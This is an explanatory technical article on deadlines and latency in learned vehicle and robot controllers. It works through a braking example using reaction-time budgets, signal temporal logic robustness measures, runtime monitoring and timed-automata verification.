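# Deadlines, latency and timing in safety constraints for learned controllers

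## What does it mean for a learned controller to act in time?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a car, it takes in speed and camera images and sets the steering, throttle and brakes. A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions in a way learned through training rather than derived from an engineer's equations.

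Safety requirements for such machines often mention time. For example, a car must start braking within 0.4 seconds of an obstacle's appearance, and a robot arm must stay still for two seconds after someone opens the gate to its cell. These requirements are called time-bounded obligations because something has to happen, or stay true, within a stated interval after a trigger. Checking one requires assumptions about how often the controller takes a measurement, how long it computes, and how long each command stays in force. Together these assumptions make up the timing model. If the real car departs from the timing model, a proof that it brakes in time does not apply to it.

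The problem of acting in time is older than neural networks. *Real-Time Computing* (Shin and Ramanathan, 1994) surveys a field built on the idea that a computation is correct only if its result is right and arrives when the application needs it. Its standard case is the periodic task, a program that runs at regular intervals to sense, compute and send a command. An antilock brake, for example, reads the pedal pressure and wheel speeds, works out whether a wheel has locked, and moves the valves. If it moves them too late, the car may already be spinning.

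### Once round the loop

A learned driving policy runs the same cycle with more steps. The camera exposes an image and reads it out, and software decodes and resizes it. The image may cross a network to another computer and wait there in a queue. Then the neural network runs, a step called inference, and its output goes back to the low-level controller that drives the motors or brakes. *PhyAI* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the total delay as the sum of the times for observation, transfer, queueing, inference and handoff to the controller.

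Inference latency is the time the policy takes to compute an output once it has its input. End-to-end latency is the time from the capture of the observation until the output is available to the controller, so it also includes preprocessing and transport. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a procedure for choosing a ready-made model for a given vehicle or robot, notes that inference time alone can therefore rule a model out but can never show that it is fast enough.

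The gap between the two can be very large. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, built a model car that sends its camera images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a small neural network computes the steering. They timestamped 528 frames at every stage, from capture to the motor signal.

| Stage (milliseconds) | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum |
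|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to host computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Image decoding | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Waiting on the host | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Inference | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Command back to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Command to motor signal | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| Whole path | 59.5 | 118.7 | 308.1 |

Inference takes 2.5 of the 59.5 ms. The Wi-Fi link back to the car adds little delay at the median but causes nearly all of the worst-case delay. (The rows do not add up to the last one because each is a separate statistic.) With larger models, inference takes up a larger share of the delay. Wang and colleagues timed vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. One of them, GR00T N1.7, takes about 21 ms for inference on a fast desktop graphics card and 95 ms on a computer made for robots. Cosmos3, a model that predicts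 future video along with its actions, takes 1.18 s on eight data-centre GPUs.

The control period is the time between two successive commands to the actuators, and its inverse is the control frequency. In a simple loop that finishes one computation before starting the next, the control period and latency rise and fall together, so they are easy to confuse. When computations overlap, the period can be shorter than the latency. For example, a pipeline can deliver a new command every 0.1 s even though each command takes 0.3 s to produce. Wang and colleagues describe a shared server that processes 32 requests in one batch. It completes about 100 requests a second, an average of one every 10 ms, but every robot in the batch waits 320 ms for its answer.

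Observation staleness is the age of an observation when the machine executes an action based on it. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) write in *When Delay Meets Drift* that "a robot that thinks longer acts on an older world." Staleness keeps growing while a command is in effect. With an end-to-end latency of 0.3 s and a control period of 0.1 s, the image used to compute a command is 0.3 s old when the command takes effect and 0.4 s old when the next command replaces it. Staleness grows further if the policy issues several future actions from a single image.

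Action duration is how long one command stays in force. It normally equals the control period, so people rarely write it down.

### Where the deadline comes from

Shin and Ramanathan classify deadlines by what happens after a miss. A deadline is hard if missing it can be catastrophic, firm if a late result is useless but nobody gets hurt, and soft if a late result loses value as time passes, like a video frame that arrives slightly after its sound. A braking deadline is hard, but braking late still lowers the speed of the collision, so a controller that misses a hard deadline shouldn't necessarily stop trying.

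Deadlines come from the application. In Shin and Ramanathan's example, an air-defence system has 15 s from detection to destroy an incoming missile, and the designers derive shorter limits for each step from that figure, such as 0.2 s to identify the missile. For a car facing an obstacle, the deadline follows from the physics of stopping.

Suppose the car travels at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a, and the obstacle comes into view at distance d. Let τ be the delay before braking starts. During the delay the car covers vτ. Braking to a standstill then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The car stops short of the obstacle if

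vτ + v²/(2a) < d,

and dividing by v gives the largest delay it can afford:

τ < d/v − v/(2a).

In *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026) call the right-hand side the reaction-time budget and use it to ask whether a remote data centre could handle a car's obstacle detection.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s² when an obstacle appears 25 m ahead. To stop in time, it must start braking within 25/15 − 15/12 s, or about 0.42 s. Braking alone takes 18.75 m, which leaves 6.25 m for the distance covered during the delay. With a delay of 0.1 s, the car stops after 20.25 m. With a delay of 0.485 s, it needs about 26 m and is still moving at roughly 3.5 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. Huang and colleagues measured a median delay of 485 ms for a driving model called DriveVLA-W0 on an otherwise idle workstation GPU. Couto and colleagues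 cite perception-to-brake times of 0.7 to 1.5 s for human drivers, and even at 0.7 s the car would need more than 29 m to stop.

The budget is very sensitive to speed, distance and grip. At 10 m/s the same car has 1.67 s. At 17 m/s it has 0.05 s, and slightly above 17.3 m/s no controller could stop it in time, however fast it reacted. If a wet road cuts the deceleration from 6 to 5 m/s², the budget at 15 m/s drops to 0.17 s. A fixed deadline is therefore only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. Sharma and colleagues point out that a system can meet the usual engineering target of finishing with each camera frame before the next one arrives and still exceed its reaction-time budget, because the frame rate does not depend on the distance to the obstacle.

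In the running example, braking must start within 0.4 s of the obstacle's appearance. This limit is rounded down from 0.42 s, which leaves a margin of 25 cm. The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Real brakes take time to build up force, which would reduce the time available before braking must start.

### The wait before the first look

A controller's reaction time starts when an obstacle appears. If the obstacle appears just after the camera takes a picture, the camera doesn't record it until the next sample, up to one full period later. Analysts of real-time systems routinely count this wait. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines maximum reaction time as the longest interval between an outside event and the system's first response to it. This maximum occurs when the event just misses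 a sample.

So if the car samples and issues commands every 0.1 s, the worst case leaves 0.3 s for end-to-end latency. At a period of 0.2 s, only 0.2 s would remain. Rounding can add further delay. If the brakes accept commands only on the 0.1 s tick, an output that takes 0.31 s has to wait for the next tick, and in the worst case braking starts 0.5 s after the obstacle appears. The median latency is a poor guide here. The model car in the table typically takes 59.5 ms, well within the 0.3 s limit, but its slowest frame takes 308.1 ms, which exceeds it.

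Recognition may also take more than one image. The braking system of Sharma and colleagues acts only after it has detected the obstacle consistently across several frames, and they count the detection delay as part of the same time budget. If the car in the running example needed three frames in a row, the third could arrive as late as 0.3 s after the obstacle appeared, leaving 0.1 s for everything else.

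Making a component faster can make the whole system react later. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three periodic tasks, in which a job outside the chain finishes early and changes the order in which the others run. This raises the maximum reaction time from 8 time units to 12. A latency bound obtained by running every task at its slowest can therefore be too low.

### Right action, wrong moment

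Mathematically, a policy is a function from observations to actions. Given an image of an obstacle, it may correctly return "brake", but whether the car meets its requirement depends on when that command reaches the brakes. Neither the function nor its accuracy score includes that timing. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026), which concerns software agents that operate computer screens, defines success as a correct action taken before the deadline. Correctness and speed can conflict. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how lowering the resolution of a car's camera images shortens inference but may lose small, critical details at an intersection.

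Most benchmarks for robot arms hide timing problems because nothing moves unless the robot moves it. Slow inference makes the task take longer and does little else. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses targets that move at 0.1 m/s. A latency of 100 ms, in which the target travels one centimetre, cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, but on another only from 86.5% to 74%. When the target moves, a delay can make the action itself wrong. A grasp aimed at where the object used to be is wrong by the time the gripper closes, whereas "brake" is still the right command half a second later, although the car has less road left to stop in.

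*SWIFT* (2026) kept a driving model's weights fixed and delayed its commands in simulation. The driving score fell from 75.6 with a 0.1 s delay to 11.3 with a 1 s delay. The delay alone may not explain this drop, because each new decision waited until the previous command had taken effect, so the car with the 1 s delay also made only one decision a second.

### Three mismatches

That confound is typical, and it helps to keep apart the ways in which a real controller can depart from its timing model.

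A learned controller's output can arrive late. Suppose an engineer allows 0.3 s from image capture to command, but the installed system in a car takes 0.485 s. Including a worst-case wait of 0.1 s for the first image, the car needs 27.5 m to stop.

A controller may run at a different frequency from the one assumed. *ODE Policy* (2026) points out that a conventional policy produces actions at the fixed time step of its training data. If each action is a one-centimetre move, taking 40 actions a second instead of 20 doubles the speed from 0.2 m/s to 0.4 m/s. The duration of a requirement stated in steps also depends on the frequency, since four steps last 0.4 s at 10 Hz and 0.8 s at 5 Hz. A higher frequency is not automatically safer. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) compares two learning methods on balancing a pole,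 with training data sampled every 0.1215 s. One of the methods performed best at exactly that interval and worse when it could act more often.

Actions can also last longer than assumed. Suppose that, with the road still clear, the policy outputs an acceleration command of 2 m/s², due to be revised after 0.1 s. In that time the car gains 0.2 m/s. If the next output is late and the command stays in force for 0.5 s, the car gains 1 m/s. At 16 m/s, its reaction-time budget for an obstacle at 25 m is then 0.23 s instead of 0.42 s.

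On a real machine, one fault can cause all three. Couto and colleagues configured their recording pipeline for ten frames a second but got between 7.5 and 7.9, with occasional gaps of up to 1.04 s. During a gap, the car kept following its last command until a watchdog timer in the firmware cut the speed to zero after 500 ms. They had no collisions at 0.15 m/s, a speed at which the car travels 7.5 cm in half a second. At 15 m/s it would travel 7.5 m, more than the 6.25 m available to the car in the running example.

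## How does signal temporal logic state a deadline and measure the time to spare?

The requirement "Brake within 0.4 seconds of an obstacle's appearance" does not specify how hard the car must brake, for how long, or whether braking counts if it began before the obstacle appeared or begins at exactly 0.4 s. A program can check the requirement only once these details are specified. Signal temporal logic (STL), which dates from 2004, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. Engineers use it widely for vehicles and robots because its formulas refer directly to measured values and contain explicit time intervals.

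### From a sentence to a formula

A signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as the car's speed or deceleration. The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality about signals that is true or false at each moment. Here, *brake* stands for "the deceleration is at least 5 m/s²", which is slightly below the car's maximum of 6 m/s², and *appear* is true only at the instant an obstacle comes into view. Larger formulas join predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with the operators "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U), each of which carries a time interval [a, b].

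The second column of the table gives each operator's meaning as *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) defines it. The third column gives the rules for space robustness, a measure explained below.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Space robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ ≥ 0 | μ is zero or more at t | the value of μ at t |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold at t | minus the value for φ |
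| φ ∧ ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds at t | the larger of the two values |
| □[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | the smallest value of φ in that interval |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from t+a to t+b | the largest value of φ in that interval |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ holds from t until t′ | for each t′, the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and φ's lowest value before it; then the largest of these |

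"Until" is the basic operator. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ". An implication φ → ψ is shorthand for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

For a ten-second drive, the braking requirement becomes

□[0,10] (*appear* → ◇[0,0.4] *brake*).

The formula means that at every moment of the next ten seconds, if an obstacle appears, the car must be braking at 5 m/s² or more at some moment within the following 0.4 s. Formulas of this form are called bounded-response formulas. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a heated system, in which the temperature must return below 90 degrees within 5 minutes whenever it exceeds 100. The requirement that the robot arm stay still for two seconds after someone opens its gate needs "always" for both operators: □[0,10] (*gate opens* → □[0,2] *still*).

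The braking formula settles the open questions, though perhaps not as its author intended. Braking that starts at exactly 0.4 s counts, because the interval includes its endpoints. A brief tap on the brakes also counts. To exclude it, an engineer could replace *brake* with □[0,2.4] *brake*, which requires continuous braking for 2.4 s, just under the 2.5 s a full stop from 15 m/s takes. If the trigger were "an obstacle is in view" instead of *appear*, the formula would apply again at every moment, so a car that had stopped safely would violate it by releasing the brakes while the obstacle was still there. If no obstacle appears, the formula holds trivially, so test drives on an empty road are no evidence that the car brakes in time.

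### The margin in metres

Space robustness measures how close the car came to failing, which a true-or-false answer doesn't show. It is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails, and its size shows how far the signal values could move before the answer changes.

Suppose the obstacle appears 25 m ahead and the car brakes fully 0.25 s later. It covers 3.75 m before braking and 18.75 m while braking, so it stops 2.5 m short. For the requirement "the distance is always at least 2 m", the margin shrinks from 23 m to 0.5 m during the stop. "Always" takes the smallest value, 0.5. For ◇[0,0.4] *brake*, the margin is 0 − 5 = −5 before braking starts and 6 − 5 = 1 afterwards. "Eventually" takes the largest value, 1. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the smaller number, 0.5. (This compares metres with metres per second squared, so the predicates need sensible scaling before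 the result means much.)

If braking starts 0.01 s after the obstacle appears, the value for ◇[0,0.4] *brake* is 1. The value is still 1 if braking starts at 0.39 s, but drops to −5 if it starts at 0.41 s. Space robustness therefore does not show when a response is close to its deadline.

### The margin in seconds

Time robustness measures how far events could shift in time before the answer changes. For a predicate p, let χ be +1 when p is true and −1 when it is false. Then

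θ⁺(t) = χ(t) × the longest time for which p keeps its present truth value after t,

θ⁻(t) = χ(t) × the longest time for which p has already had that value before t.

Larger formulas combine these values with the same minimum and maximum rules as in the table.

Suppose the obstacle appears at 2.00 s, and the car brakes from 2.25 s until it stops at 4.75 s. The car must respond between 2.00 and 2.40 s. At 2.30 s it has been braking for 0.05 s, so θ⁻ is 0.05. θ⁻ reaches its largest value in the interval, 0.15, at 2.40 s, and "eventually" returns that value. The braking could start 0.15 s later and still meet the deadline.

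The best moment for θ⁺ is 2.25 s, when 2.5 s of braking remain, so the braking could happen 2.5 s earlier without violating the formula. This is formally correct but useless in practice, because the car would start braking more than two seconds before it had any reason to. For a controller whose output may be late, the relevant margin is θ⁻.

The usual names for θ⁺ and θ⁻ are confusing. In 2021, Rodionova and colleagues called θ⁻ "left" time robustness and θ⁺ "right", because θ⁺ counts to the right along the time axis. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) swapped the names, because a large θ⁺ means that events can shift to the left.

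A positive value means that the formula holds and a negative value means that it fails, but zero can mean either. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, give an example in which something must happen between steps 5 and 10. θ⁺ is zero whether it happens only at step 10, which is just in time, or at step 11, which is one step too late.

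### Shifting the response against its trigger

Shifting the whole recording of the drive by half a second moves the obstacle's appearance to 2.50 s and the start of braking to 2.75 s, but the gap between them is still 0.25 s. Such a shift therefore cannot make the car miss a response deadline, whereas delaying the response relative to its trigger uses up the margin.

*Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) defines a measure for each case. Synchronous temporal robustness is the largest amount by which all signals can shift together without changing whether the requirement is met. It is useful for requirements set at fixed times, such as "be above 20 m between steps 20 and 30", but it is infinite for a response deadline that applies throughout a drive. Asynchronous temporal robustness is the largest limit within which every signal can shift separately,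 in either direction, without changing whether the requirement is met.

In the running example the asynchronous value is 0.075 s, half the 0.15 s margin found above, because the obstacle could appear 0.075 s earlier while the braking starts 0.075 s later. If the obstacle's time is fixed and only the controller can be late, up to 0.15 s of extra latency is safe. If the obstacle's timestamp may also be wrong, the safe allowance is 0.075 s each for the timestamp error and the extra latency.

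Lindemann and colleagues test the measures on three simulated cars approaching a T-intersection from equal distances. One car has a human driver and travels at a speed of 15. The other two are automated and adjust their speeds to 18 and 12, so that one crosses before the human and one after. Whenever the human's car is within 10 units of the intersection, the others must be at least 15 units away from it. Either automated car can go first, so there are two possible plans.

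Both plans satisfy the requirement, and both have infinite synchronous robustness. Asynchronous robustness is 10 time steps for the first plan and 8 for the second, so the first looks safer. Space robustness reverses the ranking, with 8.5 for the first plan and 16.87 for the second. The researchers then ran each plan 10,000 times with random errors in the cars' starting times. With errors of up to 10 steps, the first plan never failed and the second failed 78 times. With errors of up to 12 steps, the first failed 57 times and the second 404 times.

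When they added random errors to the speeds instead, the first plan failed 20 times and the second only once. The guarantee covers only fixed shifts of a trajectory, and a wrong speed doesn't produce a fixed shift. A learned policy calls for the same caution, because the 0.15 s describes only one recorded drive. It applies to a slower computer only if the extra latency delays the braking and changes nothing else. That is plausible for an emergency stop but much less so for steering, where each late command changes what the camera sees next.

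Asynchronous robustness also takes a lot of computation. Checking shifts of up to r steps requires at most 2r + 1 shifted copies of the recording in the synchronous case and (2r + 1)ⁿ copies for n separate signals. With r = 10 and six signals, the limit is 21 copies in the synchronous case and roughly 86 million in the asynchronous case. Lindemann and colleagues shifted each car's position and velocity together, which cut the 86 million to 9,261 and the computing time to about a quarter of a second per run.

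### Planning for the largest margin

A planner can search for commands that maximise time robustness, instead of measuring it after a drive. Time robustness changes in jumps, so gradient-based methods don't work. In 2021, Rodionova and colleagues turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good commercial solvers exist for these problems. The method requires the machine's motion to be linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the command.

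The encoding rests on counting. A variable z is 1 at each step where a predicate holds and 0 where it doesn't. A counter c then runs backwards from the end of the plan by the rule

c(t) = (c(t+1) + 1) × z(t).

At each step, the counter gives the number of consecutive steps, including the present one, for which the predicate stays true. If z is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the counter is 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0. Subtracting 1 for the present step gives θ⁺ wherever the predicate holds. A second counter does the same for the zeros, with a minus sign. The rule multiplies two variables, which a linear program doesn't allow, but because z can only be 0 or 1, the product is equivalent to a few linear inequalities. The rest of the formula introduces minima and maxima, and the solver picks the commands that give the highest value at the start.

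In one case study, a drone must stay above an altitude of 20 from step 20 to step 30 and below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The solver took 0.34 s to find a plan with a θ⁺ of 23 steps, in which the drone stays above 20 until step 53. For a mission in which two robots take turns watching an area and recharging, the solver took 49.69 s to find a plan with a θ⁺ of 14 steps. It took 2.12 s when the researchers asked for a fixed margin of 5 steps instead of the largest possible one.

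Both results are values of θ⁺, so they are allowances for running early, and the drone's 23 steps do not protect it against delay. The 2023 paper shows how serious this limitation can be. It introduces a combined measure, which counts how long a predicate keeps its truth value before and after the present moment and takes the shorter of the two. In its example, a robot must reach zone A between steps 10 and 14 and zone B between steps 19 and 23, and the planner maximises one measure at a time.

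| Measure maximised | Steps early the plan can run (θ⁺) | Steps late it can run (θ⁻) | Combined | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ⁺ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 |
| θ⁻ | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.78 |
| Combined | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12.36 |

The plan with the highest score for θ⁺ reaches zone B at step 23, the last permitted moment, and stays there, so a delay of one step makes it fail. The combined measure avoids this but takes about four times as much computing time. In a surveillance task for two drones, it reached 3 steps in 35.74 s. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) addresses the harder case in which the signals shift separately. Its algorithm avoids trying every combination of shifts and ran more than ten times faster than a naive approach.

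All these methods compute a whole trajectory in advance from a linear model. This approach suits a warehouse schedule or a drone route better than a car that has 0.4 s to react. A learned policy doesn't solve such an optimization problem when it acts, but STL robustness can serve as a reward when it learns by trial and error.

### When the bound cannot be met

When no sequence of commands satisfies the formula, maximising time robustness is a poor way to choose the least bad plan, because the minimum rule keeps only the worst violation. Buyukkocak and Aksaray propose changing the intervals in the formula as little as possible. An "eventually" interval may grow, so that the event can come early or late, and an "always" interval may shrink. Each requirement gets a score from 0, for no change, to 1, for the largest change the user permits. A requirement that needs a larger change drops out of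 the formula. The total is the average of the scores, so every requirement affects it.

A simulated robot must visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in C from 47 to 67, and visit B between 77 and 87. It can't accelerate fast enough to do all three, so the solver relaxed the time limits to allow it to reach A from step 28, enter C at step 53 and reach B by step 89. Relative to the lengths of the intervals, these changes are 4/11, 6/21 and 2/11, with an average of 0.277. For plans that maximised θ⁺ and θ⁻, the averages were 0.465 and 0.461. Those plans took 1,118.6 s and 632.9 s to solve, compared with 39.2 s for the plan with relaxed limits.

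In a second example, the first of three tasks could not be completed on time. The new method produced a plan that skipped it and completed the other two on time. Maximising time robustness produced a plan that attempted the first task anyway and was late for all three.

Relaxation works for errands, where arriving two steps late still completes the visit. It doesn't work for a braking deadline. If a planner allowed 0.5 s instead of 0.4 s, the car would hit the stationary obstacle. Averaging is also dangerous, because meeting other deadlines could offset a missed braking deadline. The method is safer when the user exempts such requirements from relaxation.

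### When a monitor can give a verdict

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a formula while the machine is operating. It has received only part of the signal, so it may have to wait before it can give a verdict. Thomsen and colleagues built a monitor that can handle this in several ways. With delayed verdicts, it waits until the formula's longest possible time span has passed, which is 10.4 s for the ten-second braking requirement. With eager verdicts, it gives the result as soon as the rest of the signal could not change it.

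In the example with the obstacle at 2.00 s, an eager monitor can confirm the response at once if the car brakes at 2.25 s. If the car doesn't brake, the monitor can't report a failure until the deadline passes at 2.40 s, because the car might still brake before then. The car's exact limit is 0.417 s, so an emergency brake triggered by the verdict would have 17 milliseconds to act.

Thomsen and colleagues also support a finer verdict, the robust satisfaction interval, but it doesn't give an earlier warning. It gives the lowest and highest space robustness the formula could still end up with. While the car isn't braking, the interval for ◇[0,0.4] *brake* runs from −5 to 1. It is the same at 2.01 s as at 2.39 s, then collapses to −5 at 2.40 s. Faster software wouldn't help either, because the delay comes from the meaning of "eventually". On a laptop, their monitor needed under 0.3 microseconds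 per sample for eager verdicts on a nested response formula, and 469 microseconds for the intervals. A simple remedy is to monitor a shorter deadline than the real one. With a limit of 0.3 s, the emergency brake would have 117 milliseconds.

The braking formula always gets a verdict because all its intervals are finite. Without the 0.4 s limit, it would require only that the car brake at some time after each obstacle, and no recording, however long, could show a violation. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) describes a formula for which no verdict is ever possible on infinitely many executions, some of which satisfy it and some of which violate it. It also cites a proof that no algorithm can always compute the earliest moment at which a verdict is possible for formulas in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL.

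A monitor can warn before the deadline only if it has some knowledge of what can happen next. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) gives the monitor a model of the machine. Before the machine runs, the method computes the sets of states from which the machine can still satisfy each part of the formula. While it runs, the monitor raises an alarm once no sequence of commands could satisfy the whole formula. Han, Li and Yin prove that the monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violations, even when temporal operators are nested, as in the braking formula.

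One of their illustrations is a vehicle approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. If the car in the running example doesn't brake, it hits the obstacle 1.67 s after the obstacle appears. The collision becomes unavoidable after 0.42 s, so the alarm sounds 1.25 s before impact. That is early enough to reduce the speed of the crash but too late to prevent it, because an alarm that is never false can sound only once the collision is unavoidable.

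The model also has to include the delays. If it assumes that commands reach the brakes instantly, a missed response becomes certain only at 2.40 s. If it includes 0.3 s between command and braking, the monitor can raise the alarm at 2.10 s, unless a brake command is already on its way. Even with the delay included, the monitor raises no alarm as long as some sequence of commands could still meet the requirement, whether or not the learned policy will choose it.

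Another approach is to predict what the machine will do. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) does this when the ordinary verdict is still undecided. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictor's errors on past data to calculate a bound that new errors will stay within with a chosen probability. The monitor can then give an early verdict with, say, 90% confidence, provided that the new drives resemble the old ones.

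A monitor can also be uncertain about the present. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) considers monitors that must estimate distances and speeds from camera-like images alone. It uses past-time STL, whose operators refer to earlier moments, so the monitor doesn't have to predict anything. The braking requirement would become "if an obstacle appeared 0.4 s ago, the car has braked at some moment since". The monitor would still give its verdict at 2.40 s.

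Hoxha and colleagues compare a design that estimates the current values at each step and combines them over time with one that directly estimates the combined result, such as the smallest clearance over the last 16 steps. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the first design had to subtract a safety margin from its estimate of the clearance ahead. This margin was 0.21 when the formula covered one past step and 2.25 when it covered 16. The second design's margin grew only from 0.33 to 0.56. On recorded Waymo traffic, the second design needed the smaller margin at every length tested.

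These margins give 90% confidence at one randomly chosen moment of a drive. A safety requirement normally has to hold throughout the drive, which is much harder to certify. In the simulation the clearance was always sufficient, and the second design could certify this over the last 16 steps 87.4% of the time. When the 90% confidence had to cover every moment of the drive at once, that figure fell to 36.5%.

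## How do timed automata verify a deadline, and does the result hold on real hardware?

A monitor checks one drive at a time, so it can detect that a car braked late but can't show that every future drive will meet the deadline. Showing that requires a model of everything the system might do, including cases in which an obstacle appears just after the camera captures an image or a computation takes its maximum time. Timed automata are the standard model for this, and Alur and Dill (1994) worked out their mathematics in *A theory of timed automata*.

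### Locations, clocks and guards

A timed automaton is a diagram of locations joined by edges, with a finite set of clocks. The locations are the stages a system can be in, such as "computing" or "braking". The clocks all start at zero and run at the same rate. An edge can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks such as x ≥ 0.08, and the automaton can take the edge only while the guard holds. Taking an edge can also reset some of the clocks to zero, so each clock shows the time since its last reset.

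One of Alur and Dill's examples uses a single clock, x. The event *a* resets x, and the edge for the next event, *b*, has the guard x < 2. Every *b* therefore comes less than 2 time units after its *a*. With more clocks, an automaton can time several overlapping delays. These clocks don't have to correspond to any clock in the hardware. Alur and Dill compare them to stopwatches that an analyst can start and check independently.

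A guard allows the automaton to take an edge but doesn't force it to. Later definitions, such as the one in *Timed Automata Robustness Analysis via Model Checking* (Bendík, Sencan and colleagues, 2021), therefore add invariants. An invariant is a condition on a location, such as x ≤ 0.30, and the automaton can stay in the location only while the condition holds. If a location has this invariant and its only exit has the guard x ≥ 0.08, the automaton leaves the location when x is between 0.08 and 0.30.

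The state of an automaton is a pair (l, v), where l is its location and v is its clock readings. When d units of time pass, the state becomes (l, v + d), provided the invariant of l holds throughout. The automaton can take an edge to l′ only if v satisfies the edge's guard. The edge resets its chosen clocks to zero, and the new readings must satisfy the invariant of l′. A run is a sequence of such steps. To verify a safety requirement, an engineer marks the bad locations and checks whether any run reaches one.

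### An observer for the braking deadline

In the running example, braking must start within 0.4 s of an obstacle appearing. Suppose the car waits up to 0.10 s for its next camera sample, then takes between 0.08 and 0.30 s to turn the sample into a brake command. One automaton models this controller, and another, called an observer, measures the response time without influencing it. The two automata synchronize on *appear* and *brake*, meaning they take their edges with each of these labels at the same time.

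| Automaton | From | To | Event | Guard | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Clear | Unseen | *appear* | none | x |
| Controller | Unseen (invariant x ≤ 0.10) | Computing | *sample* | none | x |
| Controller | Computing (invariant x ≤ 0.30) | Braking | *brake* | x ≥ 0.08 | none |
| Observer | Idle | Waiting | *appear* | none | z |
| Observer | Waiting | Met | *brake* | none | none |
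| Observer | Waiting | Error | none | z > 0.40 | none |

The clock z measures the time since the obstacle appeared. If z passes 0.40 s while the observer is still in Waiting, the observer can move to Error. The response takes at most 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 s, and the guard on the error edge is strict, so no run reaches Error and the controller meets its deadline. This agrees with the formula ◇[0,0.4] *brake*, which also accepts braking at exactly 0.4 s.

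If the longest computation takes 0.301 s instead of 0.30 s, Error becomes reachable, and a verification tool returns a run that leads to it. In that run, the obstacle appears just after a sample, the next sample comes 0.10 s later, the computation takes the full 0.301 s, and z reaches 0.401.

An engineer can easily build a model that passes this test even though the controller is too slow. Suppose the engineer adds the invariant z ≤ 0.40 to the observer's Waiting location to express the deadline. Time in the model then can't advance beyond 0.40 before the car brakes. If the controller needs a full second, the model stops at 0.40 and never reaches Error. In *Almost ASAP Semantics*, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin rule out a related mistake by requiring every automaton to accept every incoming event at all times, so that a controller can't appear safe by refusing events it should handle.

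The controller's invariants are also assumptions. The condition x ≤ 0.30 forces the modelled network to finish in time, but the analysis does not check whether the real network does.

### From infinitely many clock readings to a few cases

Adding 0.10 and 0.30 doesn't require a tool, but one is useful when many automata interact and their events can occur in too many orders to list by hand. However, clock readings are real numbers, so even the small braking model has infinitely many states, and a program can't check them one by one.

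Alur and Dill solved this problem by grouping clock readings that lead to the same possible futures. They first multiply all the constants by a common denominator, which turns them into whole numbers. In the braking model, a time unit of 0.02 s turns 0.08, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 into 4, 5, 15 and 20. Two sets of readings then belong to the same group, called a region, if they agree on three points:

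- the whole-number part of each clock, unless the clock has passed the largest constant the automaton compares it with
- which clocks show exactly a whole number
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts

The whole-number part of each clock's value, and whether that value is exactly a whole number, determine which guards hold now. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. For example, y reaches 1 before x whether x and y are at 0.3 and 0.7 or at 0.2 and 0.9. Once a clock has passed the largest constant it is compared with, its exact value no longer affects any guard.

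For two clocks whose largest constants are 2 and 1, Alur and Dill count 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. In general, with a set C of clocks and a largest constant c_x for each clock x, the number of regions is at most

|C|! · 2^|C| · ∏ (2c_x + 2),

where the product runs over all the clocks. Because this number is finite, a program can build an ordinary finite automaton whose states are pairs of a location and a region, and search it. The answer is exact for real-valued time, since grouping the readings doesn't round them. The cost can still be high. Alur and Dill prove that the problem of deciding whether an automaton has any acceptable run is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm needs only a moderate amount of memory, but all known algorithms can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

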